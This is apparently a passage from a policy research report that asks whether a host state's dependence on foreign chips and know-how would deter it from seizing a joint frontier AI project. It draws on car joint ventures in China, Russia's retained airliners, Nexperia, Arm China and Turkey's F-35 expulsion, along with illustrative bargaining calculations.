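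Other results from the study are worse for the partners. Showing a model related runs cut its errors on loss curves by 39%, and a small open model that Zhao and colleagues trained on public runs matched the best large model on those curves. A joint project's own records would probably teach a model more than public runs do, and a host that seized the project would have all of them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can also work out experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions and help pass it on to novices. This may be harder for frontier training, but a host with records of how partner engineers rescued past runs could try it after they left.

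### Learning inside joint ventures

Companies have long worried that their joint ventures train competitors. Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, studied nine alliances and concluded that partners differ in how well they learn, which shifts bargaining power between them. Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, use the same idea to explain why so many ventures break up or change hands early. They argue that a venture becomes unstable once one partner has learned enough to stop needing the other. Their explanation is close to Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but it leaves open how fast the partner learns.

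Foreign carmakers that wanted to produce in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and could own at most half of it. Many of the Chinese partners also made cars of their own. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2023) tested whether those cars developed the same strengths as the foreign partner's cars. For instance, BMW's venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines. If Brilliance's engineers learned from it, Brilliance's own cars should have better engines than their general quality would suggest.

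Bai and colleagues used ratings of faults and driving experience from the market research firm J.D. Power for nearly every model made in China between 2001 and 2014. The data covered 23 joint ventures, 12 Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner and 7 without one. They compared each car's scores on different measures to remove the effect of its overall quality, since similar overall quality between partners could simply mean that good companies had found good partners. When a venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on a measure, the Chinese partner's own cars in the same class scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese carmakers' cars did.

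Workers who changed jobs carried much of this knowledge. Extra moves by workers from the ventures to their Chinese partners could explain up to 54% of the effect, which was stronger where more of those workers were engineers and designers. Shared parts suppliers could explain up to 65%, so the two explanations must overlap. Formal transfers hardly mattered, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the industry came from a venture. Learning also took time. In partnerships formed after 2000, the partners' cars had different strengths at first and became similar only later.

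The overall effect was modest. The published version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2025), credits these ownership ties with 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' cars between 2001 and 2014. Other Chinese carmakers also improved a great deal, so most of the catching up had other causes. Working together doesn't guarantee learning either. Bai and colleagues mention the factory that General Motors ran with Toyota from 1984 to 2010. GM tried to spread Toyota's production methods to its other American plants, mostly without success.

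Staff in a joint AI project may learn faster than evidence from car ventures suggests. Foreign carmakers usually brought existing models to their ventures, whereas researchers in an AI project would develop the product together. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders spent two to four years at OpenAI before leaving. Their company's models now compete with OpenAI's for first place. But the founders were leading researchers, so a host's junior engineers would probably need longer.

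### When the bargain stops deterring the host

In the illustrative model, a patient host (b = 0.9) that receives half of the system's value cooperates as long as a seized system would lose more than about 11% of its value a year. Suppose this rate, d, is 50% when the partners sign the agreement, and the host's staff learn enough to cut it by a fifth every year.

| Years after signing | d | Value of seizure | Share that keeps the host cooperating |
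|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8V | 18% |
| 3 | 26% | 3.0V | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 4.0V | 40% |
| 6 | 13% | 4.6V | 46% |
| 7 | 10% | 5.1V | 51% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7V | 67% |

Cooperation is worth 5V to the host throughout. The agreement therefore deters a seizure for six years but not after seven, even though its terms stay the same. The partners could keep the host cooperating by raising its share to about two-thirds by the tenth year.

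The foreign partners would have to promise the increases early. If they expected a seizure in year seven, they would have little reason to send new chips in year six, and a host that expected no new chips would have less reason to wait. This is Thomas and Worrall's problem of a known last period.

The example is too pessimistic for the partners in one respect, because it assumes that learning can replace everything they supply. Learning to train a model does not give the host newer chips. Without them, even a host that kept up with every new method would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. If it sold AI services, d would therefore never drop below about 27%. If it used the system for ordinary government work, d could drop to about 6%, and the host would gain by seizing the system. Learning is therefore most dangerous to the partners if the host has modest needs or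 can get chips without the partners' help, as an American host comes closest to being able to do.

### Whether know-how goes out of date first

Tacit know-how also loses value as training methods change. An engineer who has learned to train one generation of models may find that some of that skill doesn't apply to the next. If methods change quickly enough, the host's staff will always have more to learn, and the partners will keep their leverage.

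Extending the example shows how quickly know-how must become obsolete for the agreement to keep deterring seizure. Let k be the share of the necessary know-how that the host's staff have, and let d be 0.5 × (1 − k). As before, the staff learn a fifth of what they lack each year, but now a share r of what they know also becomes useless each year. Over time k settles at 0.2/(0.2 + r). If r is 30%, k settles at 40% and d at 30%, and the agreement never stops deterring seizure. The same is true for any r above about 6%.

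Methods in AI probably change faster than that. But the host's staff would be on site when new methods came into use, and would often help invent them. New methods therefore protect the partners only if their own people learn them first, for instance by developing them in laboratories at home. Some skills also outlast the methods. Telling a faulty chip from a bad setting, or deciding which of ten experiments to drop, may not change much from one model to the next.

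Know-how can also lose its value when it becomes available to everyone. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard technique for copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine. Good free software for training models might likewise make a host less dependent on its partners, even if its staff learn nothing from them.

The speed of learning is as uncertain as the speed of renewal. Chinese carmakers' own models had 65% more faults than the joint ventures' models in 2001 and 33% more in 2014, so the gap shrank by about 5% a year. At that rate, d would take about 29 years to fall from 50% to 11%, and even very slow renewal would keep the partners safe. But car faults are only a rough stand-in for know-how, and Anthropic's founders needed only a few years.

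### The price of limiting what host staff learn

Contracts would not slow the learning much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect particular facts, but not the general skill that people take from one job to the next. To slow the learning, partners would have to limit what the host's staff could see.

The foreign partners could divide the project into separate teams and keep host nationals out of some of them. The Manhattan Project suggests that this works to some extent, since the British scientists learned least about the parts where none of them had worked. *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari 2021), which also draws on the Manhattan Project, describes a drawback. Excluding people from a secret project helps to keep it secure, but including them helps them to create something valuable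 together.

Collins found that British university laboratories saw one another as competitors, and that some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes because the instructions implied that their shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory had already filed its electrodes roughly into shape from templates, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the most expensive of these lasers cost.

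Secrecy also damages trust. In the 1950s the Soviet Union sent experts, including two weapons designers, to help China with its nuclear industry. According to MacKenzie, their Chinese colleagues remembered the two designers as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. The Soviet experts went home in 1960, and China tested its first bomb four years later anyway. In a joint AI project, host engineers would probably hold back too if they noticed their foreign colleagues doing so. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, a paper on business alliances, describes a choice between being a good partner and winning a "race to learn".

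The project could move host nationals to a new team every year so that none of them mastered any one part, but this might produce the people who carry the most knowledge. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records to trace AI staff moving between about 16,000 American firms. It found that firms with few layers of management produce versatile generalists, who take richer knowledge to their next employer. A host engineer who had worked in every team would be such a generalist. Rotating the partners' own staff, as with 18-month secondments, has a similar drawback, because the host's people get a new teacher each time.

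Keeping some of the work abroad is the strongest protection, because the host's staff can't learn by watching people who aren't there. The early years of Livermore, America's second nuclear weapons laboratory, support this. Its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955, partly because it had chosen to try new designs instead of copying. But a joint project would have the same difficulty whenever a run failed at the host's site and the people who understood the method were eight time zones away.

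Suppose, again with invented figures, that such measures halve the speed at which the host's staff learn, from a fifth to a tenth a year, and make the system worth 10% less. The agreement would then deter a seizure for about 15 years instead of 7. The partners, who have half of the system's value, would lose 5% of a year's output every year, or 50% over ten years. If they instead let the host learn freely and raised its share when necessary, they would lose about 38% of a year's output over the same period. Secrecy would become the better choice only from the eleventh year. Most partners would probably do better to let host staff learn, pay the host more as its staff learned, and rely for protection on chips and on models stored elsewhere.

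### How partners could see their leverage shrinking

Between trials that compare host-only and mixed research teams, the partners could more easily get evidence of what host staff have learned from the project's training runs. If host nationals alone staffed a third of the shifts in a run like Meta's for Llama 3, they would face about 140 interruptions. Most would be routine, so the partners should count only those that needed judgement and record how often the host-only shift called a foreign colleague about them. If the calls became rarer from one run to the next, the foreign partners' know-how would be losing its value as leverage. But a government planning a seizure could tell its engineers to keep calling even when they no longer needed help.

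The host would find it harder to hide where people go next. In the car study, learning was associated with workers moving from the ventures to their Chinese partners, but not with moves in the other direction. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps how AI staff move between companies and examines whether a company's place in that network helps to predict its later performance, beyond the number of AI staff it has. Partners could likewise use online profiles to map moves from the joint project into the host's companies and ministries, without the host's help. People who joined a secret programme might delete their profiles, but a dozen deletions in one month would also be worth noticing.

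The partners could also borrow the car study's main test. Suppose the joint model were unusually good at chemistry and unusually poor at long documents. If models from the host's own companies began to show the same strengths and weaknesses, and models from other countries didn't, know-how would probably be leaking. Distillation could produce the same pattern, so the partners would need to check whether it appeared mainly in models from companies that had hired people from the project.

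These measures would be useful only if the partners had agreed beforehand how to respond to them. In the example without renewal, d reaches the break-even rate when the host's staff have about 78% of the necessary know-how. Partners who found that the staff already had 60% would have about two and a half years to raise the host's share or move the next training run abroad.

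## What happened when states seized assets that needed foreign supply

Nobody has seized a frontier AI project, so the nearest evidence comes from other property that needed foreign supplies. Four disputes since 2019 are well documented. Russia kept several hundred foreign-owned airliners after Western governments stopped the sale of spare parts. The Dutch government took emergency powers over a Chinese-owned chipmaker that packaged most of its chips in China. A dismissed manager kept control of the Chinese joint venture of Arm, a British chip designer. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme while Turkish factories were making 1,005 of the aircraft's parts.

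The prospect of losing supplies did not prevent any of these four takeovers. It reversed part of the Dutch intervention within two months, and elsewhere it mostly added costs. It may have prevented other takeovers, which would not appear among these cases.

### Russia's airliners

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines had about 980 passenger jets in service, 515 of them rented from foreign leasing companies, according to estimates by the aviation consultancy IBA that Reuters published at the time.

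Western governments banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia and made lessors end their leases to Russian airlines. According to *Seized but Not Lost*, an analysis by the credit-rating agency KBRA, Russia put the leased planes on its own register and blocked their return, keeping about $10 billion worth of aircraft. Lessors repossessed about 78 planes that had landed at foreign airports, according to Fortune (2022). Russian airlines then stopped almost all their international flights to keep the rest from being repossessed.

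Russia had already lost its supply of parts to the embargo when it decided to keep the planes, and it could hardly expect to regain that supply by returning the planes while the war went on. Sri Lanka was in a similar position in 1963, after the United States had cut off its aid. Partners in an AI project could lose their deterrent in the same way if they stopped selling chips to the host over an unrelated dispute.

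#### How the fleet kept flying

The shortage of parts began to show within six months. In August 2022 Reuters reported that Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline, was stripping some of its jets for parts, including an Airbus A350. The government had advised airlines to do this so that the other foreign planes could keep flying until at least 2025.

Smuggling helped too. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, often through middlemen in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Russia had no substitute of its own for the planes. The MC-21, the Russian airliner meant to replace them, was due to enter service in 2022 but had not done so by the end of 2025.

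Even so, Russian airlines carried about 112 million passengers in 2024, slightly more than in 2021. The number had fallen to about 95 million in 2022, partly because airports closed and airlines lost foreign routes. The newest planes had the most trouble. In October 2024 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets because of engine problems. Airlines in other countries have had problems with those engines too, but they can send them back to the manufacturer.

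The safety record is harder to interpret. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 landed in a wheat field after a hydraulic failure, and everyone survived. The worst crash of the period, which killed 48 people in July 2025, involved a Soviet-built Antonov. Russian airlines do not appear to have had a fatal crash of a Western-built airliner in the first three years of the embargo, but that is too short a time to tell much about the risk. They make perhaps 800,000 flights a year. At roughly one fatal accident per five million flights, the expected number over three years is about half an accident, so there could easily have been none even if the risk had doubled.

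#### What Russia paid

Russia eventually paid for many of the planes. AerCap, the world's largest lessor, received $645 million in 2023 for 17 jets and five spare engines, according to Insurance Journal's *Details of Aviation Lessor Settlements With Russia Over Trapped Planes* (2024). The money came from NSK, a state insurance company, which took ownership of the planes and passed them to the airlines. Tiwary (2023), in *Air Lease Gets Insurance Settlement for 4 Jets Stranded in Russia*, reports that another lessor, SMBC, got $710 million for 16 jets. By March 2024, eight lessors had settled for a total of $2.5 billion, according to CargoForwarder Global's *Lessors reached first deals with Russia over seized aircraft* (2024). That was about a quarter of the value of the planes Russia had kept.

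Other lessors sought payment from their own insurers. A London court ruled on claims for 147 aircraft and 16 engines in June 2025 and awarded AerCap about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). Air Lease, an American lessor, had recovered 104% of its losses on 29 aircraft by December 2025, as the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Air Lease Recoups Loss* reports.

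These settlements did not restore the supply of parts, because the governments that had imposed the embargo kept it in place. AerCap even needed permission from the US Treasury and Commerce departments to take Russia's money, according to AviTrader. This is mildly encouraging evidence that partners would keep up a cut-off, but these governments were also supporting the other side in a war, which is a stronger motive than most partners in a research project would have.

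A host that wanted a seized AI system for ordinary government work would be in much the same position as Russia with its seized planes. A plane built in 2018 still carries as many people from Moscow to Omsk as it did when new, and Russia's airlines face hardly any foreign competition on that route. The comparison fails for a host that needs to keep up with foreign rivals.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips, makes simple chips for things like car lights, airbags and brakes. A modern car can need hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2018 for $3.6 billion, according to the Associated Press (2025). Nexperia's factories in Britain and Germany make wafers, the thin discs of silicon that carry the circuits, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, turns many of them into finished chips.

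On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used emergency law, to block or change decisions at Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says "serious governance shortcomings" threatened to cost Europe crucial technology. The order allowed normal production to continue. On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of the company's shares with a trustee. The government says the court acted independently.

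China soon restricted exports from all of Nexperia's Chinese sites, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). The Chinese plant had handled half of Nexperia's worldwide volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*, while the company's Chinese management puts the figure at about 70% of shipments. Carmakers including Honda and Volkswagen quickly had to change their purchasing. The chips are cheap, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in a brake system.

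The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and the government cited constructive talks and the steps China had already taken to restore supply. A wider truce between the United States and China probably helped. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's exports resume. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the chip shortage on the Dutch decision from that of the US-China negotiations.

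The retreat was also incomplete, since the court's ruling still applied and Zhang remained suspended, as Nexperia (2025) pointed out the same day. China's export block had put pressure on a minister, who could withdraw an order in exchange for chips, but the judges could not make such a deal. The court added new restrictions on Wingtech in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

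#### The halt in wafer shipments

Supplies also stopped in the other direction in the autumn of 2025, when Nexperia's Dutch headquarters halted wafer shipments to the Chinese plant. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers before the end of the year. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the unit's top executive as saying that it went from the cut-off to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the unit had resumed operations in Dongguan by September 2026.

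These reports rely on the unit's own management, and a plant can start mass production long before it replaces everything it has lost. But Nexperia seems to take the new supply chain seriously. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the Dutch company wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for setting it up. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others.

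Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier, and its revenue fell by 94%, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The fall in revenue probably exaggerates the effect of the missing wafers, because a company generally can't count the sales of subsidiaries it no longer controls. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had fallen by more than 70% since the start of the year.

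#### Two halves of one company

Of the four disputes, Nexperia's is the closest to a joint AI project in that each side held something the other needed. The company was split between countries, much as Bostrom suggested for an AI company's data centres. Its headquarters were in the Netherlands and its packaging plant was in China, so each side could stop the other from working normally. As a result, the two sides bargained over the minister's order, and the company then divided into two halves that are suing each other.

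The block on finished chips had an effect within weeks because carmakers keep small stocks and need constant deliveries. A ban on next year's AI chips would take much longer to have an effect. The closest AI equivalent to those finished chips would be something the host used every day, such as a model that ran only on servers in a partner country.

The Chinese unit's recovery is a bad sign for partners who rely on a long cut-off, but its chips are among the simplest made, and several Chinese companies could already produce suitable wafers. Huawei's years of trouble with high-bandwidth memory are a better guide to how long a host would need to replace AI chips.

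The Dutch government also took only a veto over the company, which is much less than seizing it, and gave up the veto when the consequences became clear. A host that had already broken a treaty, expelled foreign staff and copied the model weights couldn't go back so easily, because its partners would not trust it again.

### Arm China

In the case of Arm China, a manager rather than a state held on to the business. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold a majority stake in its Chinese business, which became a joint venture but would still have had little to sell without Arm's designs.

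In June 2020 the venture's board voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave and used the company seal, a stamp that makes documents binding under Chinese law, to keep control for nearly two years, according to TechNode (2022).

Arm could in principle have withheld its designs from the venture, but its Chinese customers would have lost them too. Arm's 2023 share prospectus shows that Arm China brought in about 18% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2022, the last year of the dispute, so Arm was evidently still selling through the venture. It had good reason to continue, partly because it was preparing to list its shares and investors would not have liked to see nearly a fifth of its sales disappear.

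The Chinese authorities settled the dispute. In late April 2022 the board unanimously appointed two new chief executives, and Arm (2022) announced that the Shenzhen government had accepted one of them as the company's legal representative. The city also issued a new licence and seal, which made Wu's seal useless, the South China Morning Post reports. SoftBank, Arm's Japanese owner, had been negotiating with the Chinese government. Wu again refused to leave, according to ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*, but the company's official documents no longer supported his position.

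Dependence on Arm's designs therefore did not stop Wu or remove him. It may have had some influence on the Shenzhen authorities, since Chinese chipmakers needed the designs and an unresolved dispute put their supply at risk, but there is little public evidence of what persuaded them.

An AI project could have a similar problem if its director refused to accept dismissal, so partners should know in advance which office can revoke the director's signing authority and passwords. The case is much weaker evidence about seizure by the host state, because Arm and SoftBank had a government to appeal to. If that government had held the company seal, they would have had nobody to ask. Arm China is still useful evidence about suppliers. For almost two years Arm kept selling through a man it was trying to remove, because a cut-off would have cost it too much money.

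### Turkey and the F-35

The United States leads the F-35 stealth fighter programme, and several allies help pay for and build the jet. Turkey was an early partner and planned to buy 100. In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had bought the Russian S-400 air defence system, which American officials feared could collect intelligence on the jet.

The United States, which led the F-35 programme, pushed out Turkey, a minority partner that had not seized anything. It then had to manage without Turkey, much as an American host would have to manage without its partners after taking over a joint AI project. The six jets that Turkey had already accepted were still in the United States and went to the US Air Force. Janes, a defence publisher, reported in 2023 that the two governments were still discussing the $1.4 billion that Turkey says it had paid.

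#### How long replacement took

Turkish companies made 817 parts for the airframe and 188 for the engine. The table shows the effort to replace them. Its later entries come largely from yearly reports on the aircraft, such as *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress.

| Date | What American officials expected or reported |
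|---|---|
| April 2019 | Without Turkey, parts would slow within three months and 50 to 75 jets would arrive late over two years |
| July 2019 | Turkey would be out by March 2020, at a cost of $500 million to $600 million |
| December 2019 | New suppliers found for every part, though about 15 parts could not yet reach the full production rate |
| October 2020 | Turkish factories still made more than 900 parts, and stopping in December would cost about $1 billion |
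| December 2020 | 95% of the airframe parts and 76% of the engine parts had passed their tests at new suppliers |
| July 2021 | $1.355 billion spent, and about $47 million more planned |
| January 2022 | All airframe parts and 181 of the 188 engine parts had passed |

The April 2019 forecast comes from Katz and Bertuca's *F-35 PEO* (2019), and the first cost estimate comes from *Ousting Turkey from F-35 Program Will Cost US Hundreds of Millions* (2019). The final cost of about $1.4 billion was 2.3 to 2.8 times that estimate. The Pentagon had begun looking for other suppliers before Turkey's expulsion, and replacing the Turkish ones took two and a half years after it.

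New suppliers were also more expensive. Defense Archives' *Five years after their suspension from the F-35 program* cites estimates that the change added $800,000 to $1 million to each airframe and about $300,000 to each engine. The combined increase is around 1.5% of the price of the most common version, or $165 million to $195 million annually at 150 aircraft a year.

The delays are harder to measure because the pandemic disrupted the same factories. In 2023 GAO found that a shortage of centre fuselages, partly due to Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme, could delay every F-35 delivery from 2023 to 2025 by about a month. So the lead state lost some time and money but never came close to having to stop production.

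#### Why the parts kept coming

The United States managed this partly because it kept buying F-35 parts from Turkey. Sisk (2020), in *US to Keep Buying F-35 Parts From Turkey, Despite Purchase Ban*, quotes Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's chief buyer, calling it "smarter in terms of taxpayer dollars and warfighter readiness" to let some contracts run until 2022. In a 2021 letter, Senator Lankford's office complained that the final exit had slipped by more than two years.

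Turkey could have refused to deliver parts. If the April 2019 forecast was right, that would have begun to disrupt the production lines within three months. Yet its companies kept shipping parts for a jet that their own air force could no longer buy. They presumably wanted the income, and the government wanted to get back into the programme. For the partners in an AI project, this is probably the most worrying fact in the four cases, because an expelled partner had leverage over the lead state for at least a year and didn't use it.

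Turkey had far more to lose. A Pentagon official estimated in 2019 that Turkish companies would miss out on about $9 billion in profits over the life of the aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This is 15 to 18 times what the Pentagon then expected to pay for new suppliers, and more than six times what it did pay. American officials had warned Turkey about the S-400 for some time, but it bought the system anyway, which shows that governments don't always put financial interests first.

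Turkey kept some of what it had learned from the F-35 program. The plant that Turkish Aerospace Industries set up to build F-35 fuselages also made the fuselage for Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan. In 2025 American tooling for the F-35 was apparently still in Ankara, and the US Navy was looking for a company to ship it back to the United States.

#### The offer of 2026

On 1 December 2026 President Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400 missiles and could rejoin the F-35 programme (Satam, 2026, *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*). The State Department said its position had not changed and that Turkey can't acquire the jet while it has the missiles. No one has announced a buyer or a date for the transfer (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*), although Turkey's defence minister reportedly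 wants to settle the matter before 2027.

If Turkey does hand over the missiles, excluding it will have worked, but only after more than seven years. Turkey still wanted the jet, and nobody else would sell it anything comparable. A host that seized a joint AI project might likewise return to negotiations if its partners had much better models to offer, but pressure that takes seven years is far too slow for a host that expects the next two years to be decisive.

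#### What would be different with AI

An American host might find its AI partners harder to replace than Turkey's F-35 suppliers were. The Pentagon had the drawings for every part, and Northrop Grumman was already making the same centre fuselage. The most advanced chips have no second source, and a new supplier would have to learn how to manufacture them as well as get the designs. Moving 1,005 parts with known designs took two and a half years and more than twice the planned budget, so moving chip production would very probably take longer.

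The case is discouraging for partners outside the chip supply chain, such as Canada or Australia, because the host could probably replace their contributions more easily than the United States replaced Turkish engine parts.

### Seizures that never happened

All four disputes are on record because a state went ahead with a seizure, which makes them poor evidence about deterrence. A government that considers a takeover but drops the idea after checking its spare parts doesn't usually announce this, so the four cases understate how often the expected loss of supply deters seizure.

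Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 hosts are tempted to seize a foreign project. After a cut-off, 40 of them would lose 5% of the project's value each year, another 30 would lose 25%, and the last 30 would lose 60%. All are patient and get half of the value under their agreements, so each seizes only if it would lose less than about 11% a year. The 40 hosts that need their partners least therefore seize their projects, and the other 60 don't.

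Someone who studied only the 40 seizures would correctly find that the threat of a cut-off had failed every time, and that the hosts had lost only 5% a year to the cut-offs. But these findings would be badly misleading about the whole group, because the threat had stopped 60 seizures out of 100 and the average loss across all the hosts would have been 27.5%.

Russia's seizure of leased airliners probably makes such seizures look more workable than they would be for a smaller country. Russia had smuggling routes, a large fleet to strip for parts and a big home market to fly it in. A small country with 20 leased jets and mainly international routes would lose most of the use of its planes once foreign airports began seizing them. Such a country has much less reason to seize its jets, so there is no record of how badly it would do.

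Not every case in which a host held back is evidence that dependence works, though. According to Fortune's figures, Russian airlines had about 145 AerCap planes, almost 7.5% of the company's portfolio, so roughly 1,800 were elsewhere. Other governments seized almost none of those. Some may have been thinking of spare parts, but most had no dispute with the lessors, and they also had trade, credit and their reputation to consider. If 50 of the 60 hosts that held back in the invented example would have done so anyway for such reasons, dependence prevented only 10 seizures.

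Counting seizures or counting the projects that were not seized can't separate these explanations. Kobrin's comparison of subsidiaries only partly avoided the problem, because it measured ownership shares rather than seizures.

A better test would compare the foreign property that one government seized with the foreign property it spared at the same time. If it seized property it could run alone and spared property that needed foreign parts, and the owners of both came from the same country, fear of losing that country's trade or friendship could not explain the difference. Researchers would need several such governments, because one might have spared a factory for a local reason, such as a board member's ties to a minister.

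Cabinet papers, which sometimes become public after a few decades, may also show officials considering a nationalisation and deciding against it. A note that the engineers could not keep the plant running without its foreign owner would be direct evidence that this dependence deterred them. If officials mentioned only the risk of sanctions or a lost loan, that would suggest dependence on the owner's supplies mattered less.
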